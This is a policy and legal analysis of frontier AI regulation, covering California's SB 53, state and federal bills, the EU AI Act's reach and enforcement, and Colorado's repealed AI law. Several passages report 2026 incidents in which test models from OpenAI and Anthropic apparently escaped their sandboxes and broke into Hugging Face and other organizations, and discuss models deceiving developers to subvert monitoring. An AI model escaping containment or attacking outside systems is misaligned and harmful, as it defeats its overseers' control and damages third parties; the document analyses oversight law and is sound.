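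SB 53 has some benefits even if nobody learns anything new from it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, which makes competition fairer. The law also sets a minimum for what developers must disclose when they release a model. A large developer that released a frontier model without publishing any safety results, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025, could now be fined.

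The argument about evidence is weaker because most of the new information stays with officials. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will include only anonymized, aggregated information. The office can send individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. That may be enough to inform new legislation, but independent researchers will have little information to study. The office also learns only about incidents that fit the law's definition, unless a company or a member of the public chooses to report others.

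### The incidents of summer 2026

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. They reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before that attack.

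Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. In December 2026, Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents left test environments and hacked other systems, and that the European Commission was preparing to investigate the incidents. By then, AI companies had disclosed dozens of "loss-of-control" incidents, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost.

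OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack itself. California said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This seems a strange result for a law that includes cyberattacks by unsupervised models in its definition of catastrophic risk. The explanation lies in its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

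- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

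OpenAI lost control of its models, but a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. The models also evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion, and nothing in the accounts of the attack suggests damage on that scale.

The provision on deception requires no injury, and an escape from a sandbox could fall under it. Whether this escape did depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI or just found a way out, what the test was designed to elicit, and how much the episode reveals about greater dangers. Reasonable people could disagree about each of these, which may be why the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, considers it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, even though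 the state has said it did not have to. The developer makes this judgment first, and if it decides not to report, officials can dispute the decision only if they learn of the incident some other way.

The shorter 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because both states copied California's definition of an incident and the deadlines apply only to events that meet it. The laws are better at requiring reports of disasters, which would usually become public anyway, than of the near misses that could help prevent them. This seriously weakens the argument that disclosure will build the evidence for later rules, since the summer's most informative events did not have to be reported.

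OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. As Constantin reports, the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not a model that broke into its own developer's network. For such cases, OpenAI proposed stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

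California's government had begun to consider tougher measures within two months of the attack. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" that had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, his administration set out its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that he also planned an order to prepare state agencies for AI safety bills before the legislature passes them.

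Bauer-Kahan introduced one of those bills, Assembly Bill 1, in December. It would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 people to one, require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. The disclosure duty would have made that attack reportable. The lower threshold alone probably would not have, since a break-in to a software platform need not injure anyone. The shutdown power is an even larger change because it would let the state stop a danger, whereas SB 53 only lets it seek a fine afterwards.

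Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which supports the bill, told CalMatters that SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe." State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, also supports amending the law.

These events partly support the Carnegie report's argument. New evidence about risk led to stricter proposals within five months. But California had that evidence because OpenAI chose to disclose the attack, and another company might have kept quiet.

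### How secure the state laws are

Congress could override all three laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law takes precedence over it (preemption), or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government's active opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. Shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one relies on persuading courts to strike laws down or making them expensive for states to keep. Pritzker still signed Illinois's law, and said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling,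 the Daily Herald reported. CSIS also lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Some developers would prefer a single federal law. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for writing the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would also strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers would have one set of rules to follow instead of three, but a state could no longer respond by itself when a law proved inadequate, as California began to do after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own request in August relied on California's freedom to amend its law.

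In California and New York, a developer can satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equally strict. Illinois accepts compliance with a designated federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

Three major proposals for federal regulation were before Congress or in draft as of December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The blocking power alone would go well beyond SB 53, because a delayed release could cost a developer far more than $1 million.

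The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government stop a model that it judged dangerous, but it would not set binding federal safety standards to define in advance what developers had to do.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as the FDA requires for medical devices. Under SB 53, an attorney general has to discover a breach and then prove it in court. If approval were required, a developer would have less to gain from skipping a test, because it could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied. Much would depend on whether the regulator had enough skilled staff to judge the evidence without long delays.

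The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would grant the government the widest range of powers. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would depend less on what companies choose to report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could presumably seek compensation. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, American developers would have remained mainly under the state laws until the middle of 2028.

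## Which foreign companies the EU AI Act reaches, and how it is enforced

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sets binding rules for companies that offer advanced AI models in the European Union, including American and Chinese companies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. The Act therefore comes closer than any American state law to meeting all five conditions for a binding standard. It is weakest against companies that stay out of Europe, and lawyers disagree about how much it regulates what a company does with a model before selling it.

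### Two sets of rules

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. Under *Recital 97*, a model becomes a system when a company adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

The Act regulates high-risk systems, meaning those whose errors could damage people's safety or rights, such as tools that rank job applicants. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, document how they work and make sure people can oversee them, although the EU has postponed most of these duties. The penalty clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act also bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent.

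The other set covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and its developer trained it with more than 10^23 computing operations. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

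A provider has further duties if its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A well-funded startup with few sales would have all these duties, even though California could not fine it.

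The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

### Four companies and the Act's reach

Under *Article 2* of the EU AI Act, a company based abroad can be covered in two main ways. It can place a system or model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. It can also provide or use an AI system outside the EU whose output is used in the EU. Four invented companies illustrate how this works.

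Alder is an American laboratory that trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells access to it over the internet, including to customers in Germany. The Act covers Alder even if it has no European office or servers. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists ways of placing a model on the market, including through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model), a cloud service or a web chatbot. Giving the model away in the course of business also counts. Because the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, Alder must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which could be before training ends. If Alder first offered the model in Europe before August 2, 2025, it has until August 2, 2027, to comply.

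Suppose a rival developer, Birch, blocks European users and forbids its customers to use its model in products for the EU. The general-purpose rules do not apply to Birch, however dangerous its model may be, as long as it makes the exclusion clear. Now suppose a software company in Toronto builds Birch's model into an assistant and sells it in Spain. Freshfields explains that Birch would normally count as the model's provider in Europe, but if it has clearly excluded such use, the Toronto company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. Some real developers have tried such exclusions. Tencent's license for its HunyuanVideo model, for instance, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

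Birch could still come under the Act if the output of one of its systems is used in the EU. For example, it might run a hiring tool in Texas that ranks applications sent by a company in Paris. Birch would have supplied no software to anyone in the EU, but the Paris company would use the ranking there. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which should protect a company whose output reaches Europe by chance. This rule applies only to AI systems, and it matters most for the high-risk systems whose rules the EU has postponed. For now, it gives the Commission little power over a frontier laboratory that avoids Europe.

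Cedar is a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights online for anyone to download. Under the Commission's guidelines, this counts as placing the model on the market. Cedar is exempt from the documentation duties if its license allows everyone to use, change and share the model, Cedar makes no money from the model, and the model poses no systemic risk. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If Cedar trained the model with more than 10^25 operations, it loses the exemption unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

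The law clearly covers Cedar, but enforcing it would be difficult. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but that does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. European users don't usually take over Cedar's duties. A company in Milan that fine-tunes the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. If it uses 1 percent, and Cedar ignores the Commission, nobody the Commission can easily reach is responsible for testing the model. The Milan company would have only the duties attached to its own product, such as telling users they are talking to a machine.

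Dogwood is a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own staff. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the work is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Dogwood would be covered if the model ran a payment service for European customers. It is disputed whether Dogwood would be covered if its researchers used the model only to design the next one.

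### The dispute over internal use and testing

The dispute over internal use matters because laboratories can use powerful models long before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The memorandum calls the question open but makes a case for covering internal use.

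Pistillo starts from the phrase "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". Dogwood would do this if it gave an internal system to staff in a Dublin office. Those staff could also make Dogwood an EU-based deployer. The Act also covers deployers, which are organizations that use AI systems. If the system ran in Seattle and the Dublin staff only received its output, the output route could apply.

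These arguments concern systems, but Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) responds that laboratories rarely use a model on its own, and that connecting it to tools and giving it permissions makes it part of a system. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.

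Opponents can cite the next sentence of the same recital, which states that the duties should not apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. But the sentence after that states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Supporters read this as denying the internal-use exemption to the most powerful models. Opponents can answer that the obligations become relevant only after a company places the model on the market. Recitals guide judges but do not create duties by themselves, so the text leaves room for both views. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

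Opponents could also cite Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Dogwood could argue that this covers designing a better model. Apollo Research reads the exemption more narrowly, because another recital contrasts scientific research with research aimed at a product. On its reading, a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study it would be exempt, but a model that helps build next year's commercial product would not. Apollo Research also relies on EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to laboratory scale, but accepts that the Commission could choose a broader meaning that includes research on the scale of CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

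The comparison with chemicals is not very persuasive, because computing has no obvious equivalent of a small laboratory quantity. The word "sole" is a bigger problem for Dogwood if it intends to sell what its research produces. But even if this argument succeeds, the Act would not cover every laboratory, because each of Apollo Research's routes requires some connection with the EU, such as staff, customers or users of the output. If Dogwood has none of these, it can use even the world's most capable model internally without coming under the Act.

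Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, unless the company tests in real-world conditions. This appears to conflict with the duties on models with systemic risk. According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines require providers of these models to assess risks across a model's whole life, beginning with its first large training run.

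The provisions can be reconciled if the duty covers training only once a model is placed on the market. When Alder releases a model, the Commission can ask whether Alder assessed the risks properly during training. If Alder abandons the model instead, the Act never applies to that work. Recital 97 supports this interpretation, because it excludes models used only for research before their release but preserves the duty to comply once they are released. This interpretation would give Alder a reason to be careful with any model it hopes to sell, but it does not settle whether the Commission can act when a model causes harm during testing, the question raised by the incidents of summer 2026.

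### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad. A provider must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but competent people could easily disagree about whether it has done enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to make compliance easier to test. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

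Signatories to the safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and share it with the AI Office. Pistillo quotes a commitment to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". Signatories also agree to describe how they have used a model to develop or oversee other models, and to treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Much of this resembles the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. The signatory still decides which risks are acceptable, but a regulator can ask to see its reasoning.

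Most leading Western laboratories signed the Code, with the notable exception of Meta (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer appeared on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025.

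A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which refused, has the same legal duties as OpenAI, which signed, and so does any Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe. But a company that refuses must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission judges whether they are. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith until August 2026, even if they had not fully implemented the Code by August 2025. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company has made under the Code.

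Signing therefore has legal advantages, but it also gives the Commission a definite text to compare a company's conduct with. A company that refuses to sign gives the Commission less to check its conduct against. SB 53 creates a similar problem by rewarding vague frameworks, but the problem is smaller in Europe because the Act's duties apply whatever a company promises.

### From an information request to a fine

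The Commission's powers range from asking questions to removing a model from the market. Before using the main ones, the AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue", in which the company can explain itself or offer changes.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline, but it does not have to show that the company has broken a rule. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

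If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access.

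*Article 93* gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can require a provider to meet basic duties, such as documentation. It can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the most extreme case.

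Under the same article, the Commission can make a voluntary promise binding. Suppose Alder, during a structured dialogue, offers to have outsiders test whether its model can help with cyberattacks. If the model poses systemic risk, the Commission can issue a decision that makes this commitment binding and closes the matter. Alder could then no longer drop the promise by publishing a new framework and a justification, as it could in California.

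Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, give it the preliminary findings, and hear its response. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the fines would deter

Suppose a breach saves a laboratory €50 million. A single violation in California costs at most $1 million, so a company that considered only money would break the rule even if it were certain to pay. Now suppose the laboratory has worldwide revenue of €20 billion. The maximum fine under the AI Act is 3 percent of that, or €600 million. Using the earlier condition for deterrence, *p* × *F* > *S*:

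*p* > 50 / 600 ≈ 8.3%

The European fine would deter the company if it saw more than about one chance in twelve of having to pay.

This calculation assumes the maximum fine, but the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the probability would have to exceed 83 percent. A smaller laboratory with revenue of €100 million would face a fine of at most €15 million, which could not deter a breach worth €50 million. The maximum exceeds €50 million only when revenue exceeds about €1.67 billion, and an investor-funded startup could train a dangerous model long before it earned that much.

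A withdrawal order may be the more serious threat. If the laboratory with €20 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in Europe, losing that market for three months would cost it about €1 billion in sales. But the Commission would need strong evidence to issue the order, and European customers would lose the service too, so the threat is probably credible only after a grave failure.

### The first inquiries

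The Commission began using these powers within a month. By August 26, it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. It left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

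The most important inquiry concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which describes the Euronews report, the companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

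According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission's first requests to leading developers include, among other things, questions about external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether those models run in environments they cannot escape. California had no comparable way to question OpenAI under SB 53, because the state considered the attack below the law's reporting threshold.

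It is less certain that the Commission can punish either company. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped from a test. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could act once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

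The comparison explains why a regulator should care, but it does not answer Scannell's objection. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the course of business, and OpenAI did not offer its escaped agents to anyone. The exclusion for tests in real-world conditions may not help the Commission much either, because the Act defines such tests as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose.

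A second argument looks stronger. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Both companies already sell advanced models in Europe and have signed a Code that requires them to assess risks throughout a model's life. The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model that the Act covers. One of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, which The Next Web called the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe at the time, the exemption for testing before release would not protect the company. But Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market.

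The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by December 6. Bloomberg reported that it could do so that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can therefore demand answers from American laboratories, but it is not yet clear whether it will penalize one.

The AI Office has a small staff for enforcing the Act. It employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August, and the unit has other work. The office can also call on the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9. Euronews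 reported that the panel's experts were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

To help it find violations, the AI Office has launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and a separate channel for companies that build on those providers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

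The AI Office has so few staff that it has to choose its cases. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the office should not focus only on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. She is right about the law's scope, but a full investigation of even one frontier AI lab could occupy much of the safety unit.

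The United States may also respond to enforcement with tariffs. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A tariff would hurt European exporters that have nothing to do with AI, and their governments could press the Commission to be cautious. If American laboratories expect this pressure to work, they will think a fine is less likely, and the 3 percent limit will deter them less.

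### Companies beyond the regulator's grasp

European regulators have already tried to punish a foreign AI company that had no business in Europe to lose. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool that searches them for a matching face. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €96 million in total, including €5.2 million that France added when the company did not comply with its order.

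Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. The company has no office in the EU, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which suggests it had few ordinary ways to enforce its decision.

The United Kingdom's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the following year, reasoning that Clearview served foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose activities were outside the scope of the law. In October 2025, a higher tribunal reversed that decision and held that British data protection law did apply to Clearview. The company later appealed. Even if the regulator wins, it will have to collect the money from a company based in the United States.

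Clearview is more like Birch and Dogwood than like OpenAI or Anthropic. A company with European customers can ignore a fine only if willing to risk those sales. Righini was probably thinking of such companies when she said that a US address "does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". If a company has no European business, the EU may have no assets to seize and no sales to stop.

The Act tries to reduce this problem by requiring foreign providers to appoint an authorized representative, a person or company based in the EU, before they place a general-purpose model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative must check that the provider has prepared its documentation and met its obligations, keep the documents for ten years, and cooperate with the AI Office. Providers of open models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement. Article 22 contains a similar requirement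 for high-risk systems.

The representative gives the AI Office someone in Europe to question, but does not guarantee that the provider will pay a fine. Article 101 allows fines on providers of general-purpose models and does not mention their representatives. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. The resignation would usefully warn the office but leave it without a local contact when it needed one. A company that intends to ignore the Act is also unlikely to appoint a representative.

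South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, similarly requires foreign AI companies above certain thresholds for revenue or Korean users to appoint a domestic representative. The maximum fine for failing to do so is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, while the EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue for the same failure.

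## How courts, safe harbors and deception law give voluntary standards legal weight

Most American companies that build or use AI fall outside the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois because they have never trained a model large enough to be covered. A voluntary standard can still matter to them in court. A statute may refer to it, an injured person may cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, or a regulator may pursue a company that publicly promised to follow a practice and did not.

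### Statutes that refer to NIST and ISO

Fryc compares several ways state legislatures have used outside standards. A law can require companies to follow a standard or take it into account, give a defense to companies that follow it, or make companies disclose whether they do. A company that ignores the standard breaks the law if it has a duty to follow or consider it, but loses some legal protection without doing anything illegal if the law only offers a defense. Under a disclosure rule such as the one in SB 53, the company can comply by describing how much it uses the standard, even if that is very little.

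Montana imposes a narrow duty through Senate Bill 212, which requires organizations that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk-management framework that "considers" outside standards. Because that wording is weak, an electricity company that read the NIST framework, rejected most of it and recorded its reasons could plausibly argue that it had complied.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, does not require anyone to adopt the NIST framework. But a company sued by the attorney general under the act can escape liability by showing that it found the violation through an internal review and substantially complied with NIST's guidance or another recognized framework. This defense rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes, but the act mostly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and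 few companies with a careful risk program will face that accusation. The defense therefore probably gives most companies little reason to adopt a framework they would otherwise have ignored.

### Colorado's law and its repeal

Colorado went furthest, combining a duty with a defense. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It would have required companies using these systems to run a program to find and reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The program had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act.

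Colorado's requirement was looser than an order to follow NIST's framework. It also took into account a company's size and the sensitivity of its data, so a small landlord could have done less than a national bank. Because the requirement referred to the latest version of the framework, NIST could have changed what Colorado expected of companies by revising it, without a vote in Colorado.

According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company that met all its duties under the act would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The separate defense was for companies that had broken the law. Suppose an employer's internal review found that its hiring tool was unlawfully rejecting older applicants. The employer could use the defense if it fixed the tool and otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC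 42001, or with an equivalent. If a newspaper had discovered the problem first, the defense would probably have failed. The defense also applied only to suits by the attorney general, so it would not have helped if a rejected applicant sued under another discrimination law.

None of this ever took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations in May 2024, and legislators later delayed it from February to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block it. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) objected mainly to the definition of discrimination, which exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The company argued that the act would violate the First Amendment by forcing its Grok model to express the state's opinions, and that it also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.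 xAI also argued that the act's key terms were too vague and that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders, since the company has no office there. The complaint put the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit two weeks later, also on equal protection grounds. This appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the president's executive order against such laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). On April 27, at the parties' joint request, the court barred the attorney general from enforcing the act until two weeks after it ruled on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The state agreed to this delay before any judge had considered whether the act was constitutional.

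Polis signed a replacement on May 14, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the defense based on outside frameworks. From January 2027, companies must tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the technology's role within 30 days. That person can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

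Supporters wanted a law that companies could afford to follow. Polis had complained that the 2024 act created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" at the signing, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement removes important safety and testing requirements, exempts many of the industries likely to use the technology, and does not let individuals sue. Individuals could not sue under the 2024 act either, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

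The new duties are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a company sent a notice. But the act no longer requires anyone to examine the results for all applicants, and EPIC is right that this is an important loss. Without examining those results, no one can discover that a tool rejects some people twice as often as others, and a rejected applicant cannot tell this from an explanation of her own case. The legislature also seems to expect little enforcement. It gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

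The repeal did not settle the dispute with the federal government either. EPIC thought it might leave xAI with nothing to sue over, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) also covered any replacement passed in the same session. Colorado would therefore be unable to enforce the new act against violations until two weeks after a ruling. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a July federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still named Colorado's repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination.

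Companies in Colorado may keep using the NIST framework anyway. The new act divides responsibility for discrimination between a system's developer and its user according to their relative fault, and it voids contract terms that would shift that responsibility. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that developers and users will therefore adopt the testing and governance measures that the legislature removed, to prove they were careful. As a law firm, Goodwin has an interest in predicting this, but the reasoning is sound and applies well beyond Colorado.

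### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Statutes rarely define reasonable care for a particular activity, so courts look for evidence of what careful people in the same business do. A voluntary standard can provide that evidence.

In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a South Carolina case about a child hurt on a school's monkey bars, the trial judge kept national playground-safety guidelines from the jury, and the school district won. In 2000 an appeals court ordered a new trial, reasoning that industry standards are "often highly probative" of the care a defendant should have taken, even when they do not have the force of law. A federal court in Florida took the same approach in *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012),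 holding that advisory guidelines are admissible on this question, though "not conclusive".

That qualification applies in both directions. A company that ignored a standard can try to show that its own method was just as safe, and a company that followed one can still lose. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because an entire industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand expressed his test as an inequality. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

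*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

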